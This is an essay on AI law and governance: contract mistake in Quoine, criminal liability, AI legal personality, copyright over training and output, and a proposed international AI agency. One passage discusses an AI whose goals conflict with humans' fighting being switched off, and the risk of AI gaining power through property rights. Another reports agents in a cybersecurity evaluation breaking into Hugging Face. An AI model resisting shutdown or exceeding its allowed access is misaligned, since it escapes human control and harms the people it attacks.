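On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

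In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine by four judges to one. Under Quoine's own terms, completed trades were irreversible. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that makes a contract void if one side was wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. (A related doctrine covers a party who should have known and behaved unconscionably.) But no human on either side knew about these trades until after they had happened, so it was unclear whose knowledge counted.

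The majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. The programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so the judges could trace what the software did back to the person who wrote it. They considered whether, at any time between writing the program and the trades, Boonen knew or should have known that only somebody making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The defence failed because the trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, that he thought such trades unlikely, and that he did not know about Quoine's problem.

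The majority also held that the customers' only mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. Daniel Seng objected in his commentary that the price was a term of the contract, a view the trial judge had also taken. The Court of Appeal had treated the price as a fundamental term in an earlier case, about a website that offered laser printers for S$66 instead of S$3,854.

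The majority's best reply is that the printer seller had stated the wrong price, whereas both programs in *Quoine* had worked as designed. I still think Seng has the better argument. Quoine would have lost even if the court had accepted it, because Boonen did not know of any mistake. But a future programmer might know of one and set a trap to exploit it. If an absurd price is only a mistaken assumption, the main form of the doctrine would not help the victim, and the Court of Appeal left open whether the related form would.

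The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades because any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach would be easier to apply to newer AI systems, which are often not deterministic. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of copyright subsistence in light of generative AI* (2026) explains that a user's prompt has "only indirect influence" on what a generative model produces, and that the same prompt can give different results. A developer's state of mind would therefore reveal little about why an agent offered a particular price. A court could instead look at what the person running the agent knew, which the majority's test already allows.

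### Criminal liability

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. This causes little difficulty when someone uses AI as a tool, since a fraudster who has a chatbot write the emails still intends the fraud. Some offences also cover people who are reckless or negligent. The difficulty arises when a system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human intended it or was careless enough to deserve punishment.

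Prosecutors may also blame whichever human was closest. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company had no criminal liability. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been careless, but she had not designed the car or switched off its emergency braking.

Hu Ying, an academic fellow of TRAIL, argued in *Robot Criminals* (2019) that a robot itself could sometimes be convicted of a crime. The robot would have to be able to make moral decisions of some significance, communicate them to humans, and act without immediate supervision. Hu's main reason is that a conviction publicly condemns the wrong and may ease the victims' distress. A conviction might also help identify people who were at fault, and would not excuse them.

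I am not convinced, because condemnation normally works on someone who can feel shame or lose something. A company might be happy for a court to convict its product instead of its managers. A public inquiry could establish what went wrong and declare it unacceptable without putting a robot on trial.

A 2021 report on criminal liability, robotics and AI, also by the Singapore Academy of Law's law reform committee, set out several options. One was to give AI systems legal personality so that courts could punish them. Another was to create new offences for people who carelessly make or use harmful programs, or fail to stop them. A third was to borrow from workplace safety law, which requires companies to take all reasonably practicable steps to prevent harm. The third seems the most promising, because prosecutors would not have to find someone with a guilty mind in a long chain of developers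 and users.

### Should AI have legal personality?

Legal personality is the ability to hold rights and duties in law, as people and companies do. If an AI system had it, a victim could sue the system directly. Chesterman rejects the idea as "both too simple and too complex". He considers it too simple because it would put very different technologies, such as a trading program, a car and a chatbot, into one legal category, and too complex because it tends to rest on the assumption that AI systems will eventually become persons in the way humans are. He accepts that legislators could grant AI systems legal personality, but thinks nobody has shown that they should.

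A car that is a legal person can only pay damages if someone has given it assets or insurance. A law that can force the owner to provide these can also make the owner liable directly, without inventing a new kind of person. If the law doesn't require the owner to provide them, companies could place their riskiest systems in legal persons with no assets or insurance.

The usual reply is that companies are legal persons too, though nobody thinks they are conscious. This shows that personality can be a useful legal device, but people own and run companies, and a court can find and punish those people.

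Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a stronger case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), proposing that some advanced AI systems have the right to own property, make contracts and sue, mainly for the sake of human safety. An AI system whose goals conflict with ours may have good reason to fight us if we can switch it off whenever we like. If it can gain by trading with us, and would lose those gains by attacking us, peace becomes the better choice for both sides.

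This argument only applies to systems that have goals of their own and can plan to achieve them. Chesterman wrote in 2021 that general AI was conceivable but "not a sound basis for regulation today". That was reasonable then, but the point about timing is weaker now that agents are much more capable. His case against personality as a way of compensating accident victims still seems right, but it doesn't apply to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which supports personality for a different reason. The biggest worry about their proposal is that an AI system with property rights could become rich and powerful enough to make the rights very hard to take back.

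### Training AI on other people's work

Developers train models by copying huge numbers of books, articles and pictures, and the models may then compete with the people who made those works. Chesterman (2025), in *Good models borrow, great models steal*, divides the problem into two policy questions: whether developers should compensate creators for using their work in training, and who owns what the model produces. Cheaper content has benefits, but it could make some creative careers unsustainable.

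Chesterman compares the situation with Napster, a service that let people share music for free until lawsuits by record companies shut it down. He hopes that lawsuits and legislation can again bring some order, together with a market for "legitimate" models that respect copyright and are clear about where their output comes from. In the newspaper article *Is ChatGPT Just A Copycat?*, he pointed out that training data includes pirated works, as well as material that people had shared for others to read but not to copy.

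The Napster comparison works less well in Singapore. Record companies had strong bargaining power because sharing their songs was illegal. Creators in Singapore have less of it because the country has made much of the copying for AI training legal.

Under the Copyright Act 2021, anyone may copy works for "computational data analysis", which includes using them as examples to improve a computer program. Commercial developers can rely on this exception, and contracts cannot exclude it. Some people doubted that it covered training generative AI, which became widespread only after the Act passed. In August 2026, the Ministry of Law and the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore confirmed in their *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* that the exception is meant to cover such training. No Singapore court has ruled on the point.

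The exception's two main limits are that developers may use the copies only for the analysis and must have lawful access to the works. A developer who gets around a newspaper's paywall therefore loses the protection, but ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks automated programs to stay away, does not remove it, because the file is not legally binding.

The Act is less clear about contracts. It voids terms that ban data analysis, but gives breaking a database's terms of use as an example of unlawful access. It is unclear what happens if a subscription allows only "personal use" and doesn't mention analysis. The Singapore Academy of Law has questioned whether a breach of contract is "unlawful", and MinLaw and IPOS asked the public whether the Act needs clarifying. For now, the best protection for creators is to charge for access. This suits newspapers better than illustrators,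 who need people to see their pictures online to find work.

The exception does not cover what a model produces. If a user asks for a famous cartoon character and gets a close copy, the user may have infringed copyright, and the company behind the model may have authorised the infringement. To decide whether the company did so, a Singapore court would consider how much control the company had, its relationship with the user, what it knew, and whether it took reasonable steps to prevent copying. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of copyright infringement in light of generative AI* (2026) recommends no change to these rules. It thanks David Tan, TRAIL's co-director, among others, for discussions, but notes that the people it thanks do not necessarily agree with its conclusions.

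By March 2026 no infringement claim over generative AI had reached Singapore's High Court, and foreign rulings are mixed. Two California judges found in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use. In one of the cases, *Kadrey v Meta*, it helped that Meta had stopped its model from reproducing more than 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of the authors' books. But in September 2026 a US federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. *The Rio Times* reported in "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (November 2026) that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI on copyrighted works is fair use.

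Rights owners have won cases over AI output in Germany and China, including one against a Chinese platform that let users generate the superhero Ultraman. In Britain, Getty Images lost its claim that Stability AI's image model was itself an infringing copy, and an appeal was pending in August 2026.

### Who owns AI's output?

Copyright exists to reward human creativity, but, as Chesterman notes, Britain has long protected "computer-generated" works as a separate category. The British government has since proposed abolishing this protection for works with no human author. Singapore already requires a human author, so the practical question there is how much the human has to contribute.

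Countries disagree most about whether prompting can make someone an author. The US Copyright Office does not accept that prompting alone is enough. The Beijing Internet Court recognised a man as the author of an AI-generated picture because he had chosen and repeatedly adjusted his prompts. David Tan compared the two approaches in a 2024 speech in Hong Kong called "AI Authorship: The East Leading the West?" Participants in discussions held by the Singapore Academy of Law in 2025 favoured a sliding scale, with weaker protection for works with less human input.

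In *Copyright in the Generative AI Era* (2025), Huijuan Peng and David Tan describe a "human-centric paradigm of creative authorship", which courts and legislators in several major jurisdictions, including the United States and China, continue to reinforce. This bears on Chesterman's worry about creative careers. If nobody owns text that a machine wrote by itself, a publisher that replaces its writers with AI cannot stop rivals from copying the result, so it has some reason to keep paying humans. That incentive will be weak, though, if a few quick edits are enough to make someone the author.

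MinLaw and IPOS cite Peng and Tan's article in their consultation paper, which is some evidence that a TRAIL scholar has influenced official thinking. However, they cite it to describe how the law is developing internationally, not to support a proposal for what Singapore should do.

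## The proposal for an international AI agency

National laws on liability work best when a court can reach the company responsible. If an AI system run from one country disrupts hospitals in another, the victims' government may be unable to punish the people running it, or even identify them. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IAIA) for the most dangerous cases of this kind. He modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. The paper draws heavily on *We, the Robots?*. The proposal is Chesterman's own, not TRAIL's, though he thanked Daniel Seng and David Tan for comments on drafts.

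### The nuclear bargain

In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed giving a new international organisation exclusive control of atomic power, from the raw materials to the power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted Western motives and rejected the plan. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, President Eisenhower proposed instead to spread the technology widely and ask countries to renounce nuclear weapons in exchange. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work on that basis in 1957.

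The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, formalised the bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let IAEA inspectors verify that their nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, they get access to nuclear technology for energy, medicine and farming. The recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

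Chesterman concludes from this history that neither full international control nor leaving the technology alone was realistic. He returns to the point in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay that discusses Waqar Zaidi's history of campaigns to internationalise aviation and atomic energy. Both campaigns failed, but more modest oversight of each technology survived.

### Why the agency would deal only with red lines

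Chesterman starts with industry standards, which engineers can write faster than legislators can write laws. As an example of scientists regulating themselves, he cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for gene-splicing and in effect banned experiments they could not contain. Many countries then turned these rules into laws or conditions for research funding. But almost all of the biologists worked at public institutions, and most of the field's leading researchers could fit into one meeting. AI developers are far more numerous and compete with one another. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, drew up AI principles at the same conference centre in 2017, but its list became one of dozens of such documents.

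Industry standards are also open to regulatory capture, in which the people overseeing an industry come to share its outlook and stop doing their job properly. Companies may also treat ethics as publicity. Google launched an external advisory council on AI in March 2019 and closed it less than two weeks later, after criticism from its staff and bad press.

Public authority therefore has to back up the standards, and because AI systems cross borders, some of that authority has to be global. But Chesterman considers comprehensive global regulation of AI "unrealistic and probably undesirable". States can take decades to negotiate rules, and because they need consensus, they tend to settle on the weakest version. They do best when the goal is narrow and shared, which is why they managed to protect the ozone layer but have struggled with climate change. He would therefore limit global institutions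 to red lines and leave most other risks to industry standards and national law.

This keeps the agency's job small, but the job would still be hard because the activities most in need of a global ban include some that powerful states most want to continue, such as developing autonomous weapons.

### Three obstacles in international law

The first obstacle is a lack of norms. A state may generally do anything it has not agreed to give up, and in 2021 no treaty covered AI as such. (The Council of Europe opened one for signature in 2024, but it does not apply to national defence.) Chesterman found only a general duty to take reasonable care that activities on a state's territory do not harm other states, and to warn them if harm occurs. A state that takes such care is not responsible for an accident or a criminal's attack. Space law is stricter, because under a 1972 convention a state must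 pay for any damage its space objects cause on the ground, however careful it was.

Attribution, or linking conduct to a state, is also difficult. A state is responsible for the conduct of anyone who exercises its governmental authority, even if they disobey instructions. Chesterman reads this rule as covering AI systems used by government agencies and their contractors, so a state would be responsible if its army's system attacked a foreign network against orders. It would not automatically be responsible for a private company's system. The injured state would have to show that the company's home state had failed to take reasonable care, and sometimes nobody knows where the system came from.

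Chesterman proposes a red line on untraceable AI. States would have to ensure that an AI system's conduct can be traced to an owner, operator, manufacturer or other entity with a presence in at least one state. He compares this to the transponders that identify aircraft. A system could announce itself, or carry a digital signature that nobody may remove. He rejects a register of all AI systems because it might have to list every computer program. Since criminals would ignore the rule, he would add forensic investigation, though he admits it may be impossible.

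The traceability that Chesterman's rule requires gives victims someone to hold responsible, but it does not keep a system contained. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026). The break-in would have complied with the rule because investigators could link the agents to a company with an obvious home state.

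The last obstacle is the lack of consequences for violations, because international law has no police force. Chesterman thinks this weakness is partly deliberate, since stricter laws would attract fewer states. His proposed agency would depend on its members to enforce the rules and, in an extreme case, on the UN Security Council.

### The 2021 design

The IAIA's bargain would be between the states most advanced in AI, such as the United States and China, and all other states. The early nuclear powers knew that their monopoly would not last, and Chesterman suggests that the states with the best autonomous weapons may similarly come to see that a world full of such weapons would be unstable. The other states would gain access to the benefits of AI, but he doesn't specify what they would receive. He sees a similarity between "Atoms for Peace" and the "AI for Good" conferences that a UN agency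 has held since 2017.

The agency's authority would centre on one main red line, the weaponisation of AI. In the narrow sense, this means lethal autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control". Chesterman thinks a ban is possible if it binds all sides, because states have already given up chemical, biological and blinding weapons on those terms. In the broad sense, it means any system that poses a real risk of becoming uncontrollable or uncontainable. For these systems, he thinks states might at first agree only on the principle of human control, then periodically review progress towards general AI and consider whether to limit research.

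The IAIA could also set safety standards and share information about rogue systems, much as the IAEA has kept a database of lost and stolen nuclear material since 1995. It would receive warnings of emergencies too. After the Soviet Union was slow to admit to the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states adopted a treaty that obliges them to report such accidents. Chesterman predicts that they will accept a similar duty for AI soon after the first true AI emergency, if not before.

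Chesterman again looks to the IAEA for the IAIA's structure. The IAEA has a board of selected member states that meets five times a year, appoints the head and judges whether members are complying. The IAIA would be an expert body that also involved industry, academics and activists, but its power would come from states. It need not be large, since the IAEA had about 2,500 staff in 2021, less than a quarter of the number in Tokyo's fire department.

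The biggest gap in this design is in verification. The IAEA's main task is to check that nuclear material is where it should be, but Chesterman does not say what the AI agency's inspectors would check.

### The 2026 version

On 6 July 2026, the day a UN conference on AI governance opened in Geneva, Chesterman and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, revived the idea in a newspaper article, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026). They call for an agency that would maintain a shared evidence base and support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting. It would also help governments build up their regulators and give states a trusted place to exchange information about risks from the most advanced systems, but it would not license every model.

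The 2021 paper already included much of this, including safety standards, warnings of emergencies and the sharing of benefits. In both versions, companies take part but public institutions make the final decisions, and the agency would have much less power than a world government for AI.

The article, however, omits the red lines. It does not mention autonomous weapons or a traceability rule, and no longer proposes that states renounce anything in return for the benefits. Chesterman may not have abandoned these ideas, since a newspaper article has little room for such detail. But the agency it describes would mainly provide services, whereas the agency proposed in 2021 would also have policed prohibitions.

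The proposed route to an agency has also changed. In 2021, Chesterman criticised less ambitious proposals for lacking "normative teeth and the aspiration to universalism". Chesterman and Hall now want a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies to start the work. They name Britain, France, Singapore, India and Japan among the countries that could build momentum. The agency would need the United States and China in the long run, but work could start without them.

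The new plan is further from the original purpose but more practical and easier to start. A testing and reporting body can do useful work with 20 members, whereas a ban on uncontrollable AI can do little if the two countries most able to build it stay outside.

Chesterman's view of the danger has also changed. In 2021 he wrote that AI posed no threat comparable to nuclear weapons and that agreement would be difficult without such a threat. The 2026 article describes the risks as "no longer speculative", citing AI agents, cyber capabilities and disruption to jobs.

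### Chesterman's role at the United Nations

Chesterman and Hall write that they were both "involved" in the UN AI Advisory Body, but their roles differed. According to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* page, the body had 39 members, who served in a personal capacity from October 2023. The UN's 2024 final report lists Hall as a member, but not Chesterman. In a footnote to the 2025 working-paper version of *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman disclosed that he was Principal Researcher for the body when the report was drafted.

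His influence on the United Nations report seems clear. Its passage on the limits of the nuclear comparison nearly repeats his 2021 paper, including the remark that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons are likely to be neither. The report doesn't identify who drafted the passage.

The members disagreed with him on the main question, however, deciding that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring and enforcement "has not been made thus far" and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office instead. They also listed developments that might justify an agency later, such as the prospect of uncontainable systems, the use of untraceable ones, or signs of superintelligence. The first two closely match Chesterman's red lines. The 2026 article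 invokes the body but does not mention that it had declined to recommend an agency.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors can weigh the material, seal it and compare it with a country's records. AI has no ingredient quite like this. Anyone who has a model's files can copy them in minutes. Chesterman also concedes that AI is an "amorphous term" with very wide uses.

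The closest equivalent is advanced computer chips. They are physical objects that few companies can make, and training the largest models takes huge numbers of them in data centres that are hard to hide. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent, according to a UN scientific panel finding reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Inspectors who could count chips in those two countries would therefore cover most of that computing power.

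However, counting chips would not reveal what they were being used for, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer of them. Counting could help to control the training of the most powerful models, but not the copying of a finished model. It would do even less to control autonomous weapons, which can run on modest hardware and are the clearest case for a ban in Chesterman's 2021 design.

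The comparison with the IAEA also requires the agency to have a benefit to offer in exchange for restraint. Many governments want one. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Geneva conference, governments were the only group to put help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. But companies own most of the technology, so states would have to buy it or compel its owners to share it. Countries can also download capable Chinese models without promising anything, and most of the countries that want help have no dangerous AI programme to give up. The most important restraint would have to come from the United States and China, which need the agency's help least. They might still limit themselves if each feared the other's systems enough, but that would be more like arms control between rivals than the IAEA's bargain.

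The IAEA's record is mixed. Few countries have nuclear weapons, and in the early 1990s the agency verified that South Africa had dismantled its bombs. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, which led the IAEA to seek wider rights of access. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

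Iran hid a uranium enrichment plant until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. A 2015 agreement limited enrichment and gave inspectors much more access, in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to near weapons grade. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

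In these cases inspectors could often detect that something was wrong, but what happened next depended on powerful governments. Detection also took years, and an AI agency might not have that long.

### Several institutions, or no new agency

The main alternative to a single agency is a set of overlapping institutions, each doing the work it does best. Standards bodies would write technical rules, national AI institutes would test models, and groups of countries would agree on principles. This design uses organisations that already have staff and members, and if political disputes block work in one, it can continue in another. The United Nations advisory body tended to favour this design. It cited as one example the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 group of rich democracies set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force has no founding treaty, but its members review one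 another, and countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations.

Chesterman's best reply is that existing initiatives leave out many countries. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, he cites the advisory body's finding that the seven G7 countries belonged to all of the prominent AI governance initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. Overlapping bodies can also let companies and governments pick whichever forum has the weakest requirements. Since 2026, the two designs have been much closer, as Chesterman and Hall want to bring the existing network of national AI institutes into a global body rather than replace it. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether the network needs a centre, and a modest one seems worthwhile if it brings in countries that cannot afford their own testing institutes.

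Other critics oppose creating any agency. They argue that it would cost money, move slowly and depend on companies for much of its information, and that it might give the public a false impression that somebody was in control. Chesterman accepts that states are wary of sharing secrets in bodies with universal membership, which lends these critics some support.

Chesterman answers that the alternative is to build an agency after a disaster. In 2021, he warned that institutions that might have prevented the first AI emergency would then "need to be created in a hurry" to prevent the second. The advisory body also accepted that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Chatham House, looks at how a crisis could lead to global coordination and how to prepare for one.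 A sensible first step would be an AI version of the Chernobyl notification treaty, which would need only a small staff and would not require states to agree on much else.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The Geneva conference of 6 and 7 July was the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), but did not set up an agency. States disagreed even on basic language. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s contributors thought the recurring theme of access to AI could produce real commitments, which lends some support to the idea of a bargain.

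The main outcome was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that this could strengthen other countries' collective position but not counter American and Chinese dominance. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate beyond it.

The UN's scientific panel has a longer remit of three years. Its 40 members, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report in Geneva. They warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence. The panel already does part of what Chesterman and Hall want from an agency, but it cannot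 set standards or investigate incidents.

The White House adviser sent to Geneva emphasised adoption and economic growth. The main US initiative is Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips and minerals that had 24 signatories by the summer. China has gone further towards a new institution by proposing its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised, speakers noted that no Western countries had joined, and described it as more an exercise in optics than a clear commitment.

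The United States has since announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Also in November, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's "Trump warns against robust regulations..." (November 2026). In 2021, Chesterman wanted an international agency to provide an incident channel, among other things, but the US-China channel covers only those two countries.
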